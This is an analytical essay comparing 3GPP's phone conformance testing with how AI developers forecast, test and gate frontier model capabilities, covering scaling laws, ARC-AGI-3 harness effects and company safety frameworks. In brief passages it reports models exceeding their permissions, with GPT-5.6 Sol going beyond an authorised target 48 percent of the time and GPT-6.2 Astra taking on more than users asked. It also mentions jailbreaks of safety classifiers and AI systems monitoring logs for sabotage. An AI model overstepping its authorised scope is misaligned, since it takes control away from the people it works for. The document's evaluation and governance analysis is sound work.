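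Park and colleagues read the specifications for the two protocols to see what the existing tests were missing, and derived 1,848 messages that a phone should reject. They sent these to 43 devices with modems from five manufacturers, at different stages of connecting to a network. Every device handled 1,536 of the messages properly. The other 312 messages exposed 26 flaws, 22 of them new, along with some differences in error handling that the specifications allow. The most serious flaw affected every device with a Qualcomm modem made before the company fixed it, and the fix took almost a year. Two recent devices also had a flaw that the modem's manufacturer had fixed in 2016, and a standing test for it would probably have caught its return.

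Running the tests took about eight hours per device, which is easily manageable for a manufacturer. Deciding what the right answer was took most of the effort. In one case, the specification stated that the network "should" wait until security was active before asking a phone for its radio capabilities. All the phones answered such requests before security was active, which other researchers had described as an information leak. A 3GPP representative explained that some members had wanted "shall", but network equipment makers had objected because of performance, and "should" was the compromise. Park and colleagues therefore removed the case from their list of faults, since the phones conformed to the specification, even if the specification itself was too permissive.

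Chen and colleagues used software to derive test procedures for 22 security requirements from the text of the 4G specification. They ran the procedures on 22 devices and found 197 violations. No device met all the requirements, and the average device violated about nine. The iPhone 13, then among the newest phones, violated seven.

#### The same trouble in 5G

*Logic Gone Astray* (Tu, Al Ishtiaq and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of requirements in a single 5G specification at about 8,000. The researchers compared phones with one another instead of writing a test for each requirement. Their software sent sequences of messages to 17 commercial 5G modems and built a model of how each one responded. Where two modems responded differently to the same sequence, the researchers checked the specification to see whether either was wrong. With two open-source implementations included, they found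 2,044 differences, which they traced to 22 separate problems. Attackers could exploit 13 of these. The method can't reveal a mistake that every manufacturer has made.

Only two of the 22 problems threatened to stop a phone and a network from working together. The researchers were looking mainly for security flaws, so this isn't a fair sample, but it is what one would expect if conformance testing worked as intended. Phones mostly work with honest networks, which is what the designers of the testing wanted.

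The newest study, *Semantics Over Syntax* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested how phones handle messages that they can decode but whose contents make no sense, such as a value outside its permitted range or two settings that contradict each other. The researchers used a language model to help extract the relevant rules from 3GPP's documents, then sent messages that broke those rules to eight commercial 5G phones. They found seven new vulnerabilities. Some modems crashed, and affected phones often could not reconnect until someone restarted them. The confirmed flaws affected 64 chip models, used in more than 542 phone models.

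Testing every combination of fields wouldn't have been practical. One connection set-up message in the study had 939 fields, which makes 440,391 pairs that might conflict. Huang and colleagues estimated that testing all the pairs would take about 1,170 days for one message on one phone.

All these devices were commercial products, and most had probably passed GCF or PTCRB certification. Hardly any of the certification tests covered these faults, so the results don't show that certification failed. They do show that a pass is little evidence of how a phone will behave in situations nobody wrote a test for. Premise 3 requires tests to establish that an AI model lacks what it should not have. Phone testing is weakest at establishing this kind of absence, even with thousands of pages describing what a phone should do.

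### Who holds the gate

Premise 1 should say that a maker that wants operators to sell its phone normally has to get it through tests of the functions the maker claims it has. Regulators, GCF, PTCRB and the operators decide whether to approve each device, rather than each release. 3GPP supplies the requirements and most of the conformance tests. To copy this arrangement, AI developers would submit each model for testing before its launch, whether or not anyone published numbered releases. The testers would still need the advance description that premise 2 assumes.

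## Whether an AI capability can be specified before the model exists

Using 3GPP's releases as a model for AI requires developers to describe capabilities in advance, as 3GPP members describe features. Developers can do this for some capabilities, such as programming, but they can't list everything else a model will be able to do, and those other abilities are a large part of what a release process should catch.

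If a phone fails RAN5's paging test, the modem maker's engineers know roughly where to look for the fault, because they wrote the code that checks paging messages for the phone's identity. A language model's ability to find flaws in software has no such hand-written code behind it, because it comes from training, which adjusts billions of weights at once.

### What scaling laws predict

Before training a large model, developers do know roughly how well it will predict text. They get this from scaling laws, which are formulas that they fit to small training runs and extrapolate to bigger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best-known versions in 2022:

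L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. To calculate it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next, then average the results. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants fitted to the smaller runs. One of them, E, is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next.

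Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Using ten times the weights and ten times the text takes about a hundred times the computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from about 14 to 16 percent. Other researchers have since refitted the constants, but developers still use formulas of this kind to plan very expensive training runs.

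The formula has no term for any particular task. The loss is an average over all the text, most of which has nothing to do with chemistry or computer security. A fall from 1.94 to 1.81 could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from much better guesses in a few rare passages, so two models with the same loss could have rather different skills.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

On some tasks, larger models have abilities that are absent in smaller ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called these abilities emergent. By that definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from small models, because scores near zero don't show when performance will rise. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the creators of BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, had already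 proposed measuring linearity, which is how steadily a score improves with scale, and breakthroughness, which is how far success is confined to the largest models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. In arithmetic with long numbers, for example, the usual score gives no credit unless every digit is right. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved gradually with size.

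Steady progress in a model's per-step reliability can produce a jump in its success on a whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model must get every step right, and its errors are independent. Its chance of success is then its per-step reliability raised to the 20th power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

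When a model's accuracy on individual steps rises from 90 to 99 percent, a researcher scoring those steps sees ordinary progress, but a user who needs the whole task done sees the model go from failing most of the time to usually succeeding. Real models can do better than the figures in the table because they sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about many of the early examples. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept that a different metric sometimes removes the jump, but they cite later work in which some breakthroughs stayed abrupt. This disagreement matters less for a release process than it might seem. A program that is 95 percent correct may not run at all, so partial credit is often a poor guide to what people can do with a model. A gradual measure helps a forecaster only if she knows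 in advance which one to follow and can predict it accurately.

### How accurate the forecasts are now

To forecast a task score, researchers often add a second formula that converts prediction error into a score. Lourie and colleagues give a common version, y = a·exp(c·x) + b, where y is the score, x is the model's prediction error on a chosen body of text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. If the formula holds, researchers can fit the constants on cheap models and calculate the score of an expensive one before training it. One reason to expect it to hold is that two models with the same prediction error tend to get similar scores, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text.

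Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39 percent. On some of the others, larger models did worse, or scores rose and then fell. Scores on other tasks were too noisy or showed no trend, and on a few they stayed flat before rising suddenly.

Details of the method could change the result completely. With one group's models, scores on a test called CommonsenseQA rose and fell as prediction error declined, while another group's models followed a clean trend on the same test. The groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On another test, BoolQ, one group couldn't see a trend because its models were too similar to each other. So some of the irregularity comes from how people run these studies, and a company with more money and tighter control over its experiments can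 probably beat 39 percent. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may solve the problem.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained to continue the curve of a model's past scores. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, against 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped formula. It also worked on tasks and model families it had not been trained on. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, but the method needs scores from earlier in the model's training, whereas 3GPP delegates describe a feature before anyone has built it.

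Forecasts of a model's scores may also have a minimum error. *Signal and Noise* (2025) used small models to predict how a model with 13 billion weights would do on 30 tasks. A large model's score varies a little even between the last few saved copies from its training, and the study's hypothesis is that forecast error can't reliably be smaller than this variation. Some individual tasks, such as short trivia questions, were easier to predict than an average over many tasks.

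A two-point error that is small for a trivia test can be large for a long task. Suppose a forecaster expects a model to get 97 percent of steps right, and the true figure could be anywhere from 95 to 99. By the earlier calculation, the model's chance of completing a 20-step task is then between 36 and 82 percent. Someone deciding whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack on its own would want a narrower estimate.

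These methods also require an existing test. A developer can estimate next year's score on a programming exam that exists today, but no method can forecast an ability that nobody has thought of testing.

### The case of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of a test whose scores rose very fast. It is a set of small puzzle games from ARC Prize, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions. In each game the model sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

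The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people needed when they first played the game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each level earns between 0 and 115 percent, depending on efficiency, and that the final score is the average across games and can't exceed 100 percent. The human baseline for each level is demanding because it is the median among only the players who completed that level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

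A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each new grid and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately plain and the same for every company. ARC Prize has since added a second harness type, which uses the memory features each company built for its own models. The table's March and July scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

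| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

An older test, ARC-AGI-2, would have given little warning. It uses static puzzles, and ARC Prize's *Results* shows OpenAI's models moving from 92.5 percent in July to 95 percent in September. The newer test's designers were also surprised. Before the launch, they expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even on games the models eventually solved. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted harness, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize now thinks the pattern is closer to all or nothing, in that once a frontier model has grasped how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently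 as a person.

Some of the rise had little to do with new models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarise old material instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with the weights unchanged.

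Zeng and colleagues went much further with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95 percent on the public games, and a combination of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, reached 99 percent.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that the harness caused a low score, and the public games are easier to prepare for than the ones ARC Prize holds back, but the gap is still enormous. If OpenAI had been required in July to declare how well GPT-5.6 Sol could learn an unfamiliar game, it could have accurately reported either 13 percent or 95 percent for the same weights on the same games. The declaration would therefore have had to name the harness as well as the model.

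### What others can add after the launch

A phone maker's declaration of a phone's functions stays accurate until the maker changes the phone, because apps can't give the modem a radio protocol it lacks. An AI developer's declaration would go out of date more easily, because customers and outsiders can increase what a model can do without changing its weights.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements non-model gains. They argue that testing a model before launch becomes less informative as these gains account for more of the progress. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would have to follow any rules on the subject.

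One source is more computation per answer. A model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and pick the best attempt. On ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. It scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning, so more reasoning does not always raise the score. Extra computation can also let a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

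Outsiders can also build tools and scaffolding, which is software that breaks up a task, calls the model repeatedly and keeps track of the results. A harness for a puzzle game is a simple scaffold. Google, the model's developer, built the scaffold for Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 Big Sleep became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. In 2025 an outside group, sponsored by the Chinese state, built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for its own operations. Building a scaffold takes skill but much less money than training a model, and anyone can copy the design once it is public.

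Some users also have resources the developer lacks, such as classified data or specialised equipment. A government might combine a model with secret knowledge of software flaws, and the developer could not test the combination or know how strong it was.

Task scores also depend on information in the prompt. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) proposes a formula for them that includes both the computation used in training and the amount of context provided. So forecasting even one model's scores requires assumptions about how people will use it.

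Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still sets the limit, since most of the impressive scaffolds use models at or near the frontier. They agree that the base model matters, but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if the highest level stays the same. Their evidence gives the objection some support, because extra reasoning did little for models before about 2024. The base model probably limits what others can add to it, but nobody knows on launch day where that limit is.

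Forecasting might reduce the uncertainty about some gains. Goemans and colleagues think gains from extra computation are the most promising to forecast, because researchers are finding scaling laws for them. Gains from scaffolds are harder to predict, since someone may have a better idea. For restricted assets, even today's gain is difficult to measure.

### What a developer can write down

Developers still have some control over what a model learns to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend heavily on programming data, presumably because it reliably makes models better at programming. A developer can also set a minimum before training, for example that the next model must solve 80 percent of the problems in a certain test. It can forecast whether the planned run will reach that score, check progress during training, and train for longer or change the data if the model falls short. Such a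 minimum is the closest AI comes to a 3GPP feature. It remains valid even if the model is later found to do better with more computation or a cleverer harness.

Developers can write down intended behaviour too. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should act, puts OpenAI's own rules before the instructions of a business that builds on the model, and the business's instructions before the user's. This ranking concerns how a model should use its abilities rather than what those abilities are, so OpenAI can write it for a model that doesn't exist yet.

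Such rules can lead to tests that closely resemble conformance tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's product safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, OpenAI based this new test partly on an earlier incident, so it came after the failure it was meant to catch.

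The good result may not have carried over to the next models either. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of GPT-6.2 Astra by a writer who follows new models closely, criticises the model for often taking on more than the user asked for. The review relies on impressions and users' reports, so a controlled test might find otherwise. Even so, a phone maker that keeps its paging code can expect the next phone to answer pages correctly, whereas an AI developer has to train the behaviour into each new model and test it again.

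For an AI model, a maximum is much harder to specify than a minimum or a behaviour. The mobile industry routinely sets maximums, such as the limit on a phone's transmitting power, which an engineer can meet by choosing a suitable amplifier and control circuits. An AI developer can state a limit just as clearly, for example that a model must be unable to help a novice make a biological weapon. Leaving some of the relevant material out of the training data may help, but the developer has no component that guarantees the result, and the limit would have to hold for every prompt, tool and scaffold that anyone invents later.

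Developers can make a claim about a model's maximum capability more manageable by saying whose efforts it covers. Goemans and colleagues describe a shift from asking what a model can do at all to asking what someone with given resources could get out of it in a given time. Testers can try to imitate "a novice with $10,000 and three months", although new scaffolds could still make their answer out of date.

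Premise 2 therefore holds for minimums and for intended behaviour. It fails for the complete list of capabilities that a copy of a 3GPP release would need. A developer can state a maximum, but may not know how to build a model that stays within it. More modestly, a developer can still name a dangerous level of ability in advance and commit to stronger safeguards if a model reaches it.

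## Capability thresholds as a substitute for feature lists

A capability threshold is a dangerous level of ability that a developer names in advance. The developer tests new models for it and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. Anthropic (2026) describes such promises as conditional, or if-then, commitments. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic has to block such requests and better protect the model's weights against theft.

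3GPP members choose a release's features and freeze date in advance. Under a threshold policy, test results trigger new requirements, so several models in a row may trigger none before one crosses two thresholds at once. 3GPP moves an unfinished feature to the next release, but a developer can usually release a model that crosses a threshold as soon as its safeguards are ready, with the dangerous ability still in its weights.

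The approach is now common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Some laws now require large developers to publish such policies.

### Re-testing at four times the compute

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, grouping safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details when it knew more about the models that would need them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

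This works only if someone tests a model before it passes the threshold. Anthropic's early rule was to re-test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for improvements in method. If a developer uses three times the computation and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic also re-tested after every three months of improvements made after the main training.

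The original policy included a safety margin, so that tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The effective compute of a model that had just passed could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of that level.

This rule is the closest thing in AI to 3GPP's numbered increments, since each step has a known size and ends with a test. But it measures the inputs to training, not the resulting capabilities. The scaling law quoted earlier predicts that doubling both the weights and the training text, which takes about four times the computation, lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.89, but nobody can tell from that drop whether the model has become useful to a bomb maker.

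In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods couldn't predict margins with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The delay hardly matters, but leaving out such techniques can matter a lot, as the effect of harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests.

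In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed margin and extended the three-month interval to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams test often rather than well. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has a compute rule. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic has therefore moved from steps in compute towards dates like 3GPP's, although its dates are deadlines for reports on existing models, not for decisions about the next one.

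### ASL-3 and the threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed it.

Anthropic later described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high, because answering questions about a pathogen is easier than growing one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

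Critics often object that thresholds are vague, and Anthropic mostly agrees. Since October 2024 its policy had dealt with this by requiring a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so doubt led to stronger safeguards. This seems sensible when a test can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it worked for ASL-3 because Anthropic could afford the safeguards. It will be harder to follow if the next safeguards cost much more, or if nobody knows how to build them.

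Anthropic had planned four layers of protection against misuse. Access controls would set looser or stricter safeguards for different users, so a vetted research partner might get exceptions. Classifiers, separate models trained to recognise dangerous content, would check prompts and answers in real time. A slower system would scan conversations with a cheap model and pass suspicious ones to a better model. Staff would also look for new prompts that get around safeguards (jailbreaks) and retrain the classifiers to catch them.

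Even a clear commitment depends on the company carrying it out everywhere. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, which limits the danger, but the gap lasted eleven months.

### The February 2026 revision

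The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

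Anthropic gave three reasons. Ambiguous test results made a weak public case for action, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. For instance, the research institute RAND has said that a security standard that would stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

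These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If a careful developer pauses and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

Some conditional promises to delay remain for "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. These promises depend on competitors as well as on the model.

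- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety cases, Anthropic will delay as needed until it at least matches them.
- If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

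None of these promises covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably when a delay would be hardest and most controversial. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. In February it set a goal of being able, by January 2027, to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It marked the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The work is useful and its result can be checked, but whether Anthropic meets the goal doesn't determine whether it may release a model.

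### A threshold met by forecast

The threshold for automating AI research has since become the most important case. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, provided automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally rises ninefold in a year, it would have to rise 81-fold.

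*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because only the earlier one was about a single model.

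Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

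Acting on a forecast is reasonable here, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already done. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts. Zinner notes that it also hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and complete logs of critical AI development. Other AI systems would search these logs for signs of sabotage or theft. Anthropic does not plan an automatic pause. It is also unclear whether its promises to delay now apply, because they cover models that cross the threshold, but Anthropic has met it on the basis of a trend.

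### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

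| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Abilities that trigger safeguards | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automating research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automating AI research and misalignment |
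| What has to follow | Planned safeguards for each threshold, with stricter ones recommended to the industry | At High, safeguards before deployment; at Critical, during development too | Security and deployment safeguards, with a safety case before broad deployment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

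OpenAI published a second document in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws, but OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The description of Google DeepMind's approval step comes from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and policies.

At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. Anthropic has two additional checks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must both approve. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Phone makers also declare their own products compliant, but they use independently validated tests, and operators can refuse the phone.

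Outside readers have criticised the other two frameworks for leaving so much to the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, welcomes the clearer structure but objects that OpenAI generally doesn't state how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Without that, the post argues, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest update an improvement overall but finds its new governance section thin.

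### Changing the thresholds

3GPP members need their competitors' agreement to change a frozen specification, but an AI developer can rewrite its own thresholds at any time. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its board must approve each change after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a log of the changes.

Most of the changes were small, and some had good reasons. The original policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the capability level it had chosen didn't justify ASL-3, and made it a checkpoint for further tests. In July 2026 it specified that the threshold for automated research is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement,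 which had "proven difficult to operationalize". But it was already close to the threshold when it made this change, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the change was motivated by better understanding or by convenience.

OpenAI's list has changed too. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 framework no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, included risk tiers for harmful manipulation. Fortune also reported criticism of a clause in the 2025 framework that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

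The strongest public attack on Anthropic's revision came on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre specifically cited the dropped commitments to pause. The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the centre's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

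The signatories are right that the pledge is weaker, as the 2025 and 2026 texts show. "Quietly" is a less fair description of the February revision, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation. It better describes the November decision on automated research, since Zinner found no announcement of it apart from the securities filing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already defended the change in October, in a public reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his defence as a need for flexibility. Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as adopting strict biological safeguards and supporting state regulation. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might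 develop advanced AI first. It proposed legislation that would set speed limits to prevent full self-improvement and require independent evaluators inside the companies.

The disagreement is about what a pause by one leading company would achieve. If rivals carried on, Anthropic would lose influence and the public would gain little. But if a pause would persuade governments to act or rivals to follow, Anthropic gave up its most valuable promise. GovAI sees merit in a company being honest about what it can do alone, but worries that other developers will weaken their policies in response.

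### Dangers missing from the list

Thresholds also cover only dangers that someone anticipated. Anthropic added its threshold for AI research in October 2024, a year after publishing its first policy. Its current list has no threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have one. A model that became very good at breaking into computers would trigger safeguards under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, but Anthropic would have to rely on its other policies.

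The developers try to address this by looking beyond their lists. Anthropic treats its listed threats as a minimum and must explain in each risk report how it chose the catastrophic risks it assessed. Google DeepMind (2025) includes systematic risk identification in its assessments, and OpenAI has a second list of research categories for abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. These searches should catch some dangers earlier. But an ability that nobody has considered has no threshold, so a developer could release a model with it before any of these policies required a safeguard.

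## How 3GPP tests machine learning inside its own networks

Some functions in phones and base stations now rely on trained models, so 3GPP has already had to work out how to test software that nobody wrote line by line. These models are tiny compared with a frontier model, and each does one job, so they are about the easiest trained components 3GPP could have started with.

### Trained models in Release 19

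3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (2022), or TR 38.843, began as a Release 18 report on using trained models over the radio link. Members then added three uses of these models to Release 19.

One use of machine learning is choosing beams. A 5G base station can concentrate its signal into narrow beams, and the phone normally has to measure many of them to find the best. A model can predict the best beam from measurements of a few, or from earlier measurements. Another use is predicting the radio channel. Phones regularly report how the channel is distorting signals so that the base station can adjust its transmissions, but these reports go out of date as the phone moves. A model can estimate the channel's state a few milliseconds ahead. The remaining use is positioning, where a model helps work out a phone's location from radio measurements.

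A fourth use, compressing the channel reports, needs two matching models, one in the phone and one in the network. Members kept studying it during Release 19 and started specifying it in Release 20.

3GPP members specify the messages around a machine learning model, such as those a phone sends to declare that it has one and those the network sends to switch it on, but they have not standardised the models. 3GPP (2025) reports that the algorithms are proprietary, and that Juan Montojo of Qualcomm, who manages the work, told a conference in February 2025 that there were no plans to standardise the models. He expected trained models to do best on complex problems that engineers now solve with rules of thumb, and less well where an exact solution already exists.

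This leaves two separate kinds of testing. In its general description of the 5G radio network, 3GPP requires companies to train, validate and test a network model before deploying it, but "test" here means the developer's own check on data held back from training. Conformance tests check the resulting function from outside, and they are late, as they usually are. 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025), the September change request that added the feature to the general description, lists no test specifications as affected. In November 2025, 3GPP's phone-testing group, RAN5, was still hearing a proposal for the work.

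### What a trained function has to achieve

RAN4, the group that sets radio requirements, has worked out much of the approach to testing. 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* is an August 2025 draft from 21 organisations, including Apple, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung. It gives two possible goals for a test: to check whether a particular model or function runs properly, or whether it improves performance by a minimum amount in a fixed scenario.

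Testers can check that a model runs properly only after someone defines "properly", even though this goal seems closer to an ordinary conformance test. A beam predictor, for example, has no written rule for turning measurements into a choice of beam. RAN4 considered including a baseline model in the specification for comparison, but left the question open. The other goal requires only a measure of the result, so it suits models whose workings are secret.

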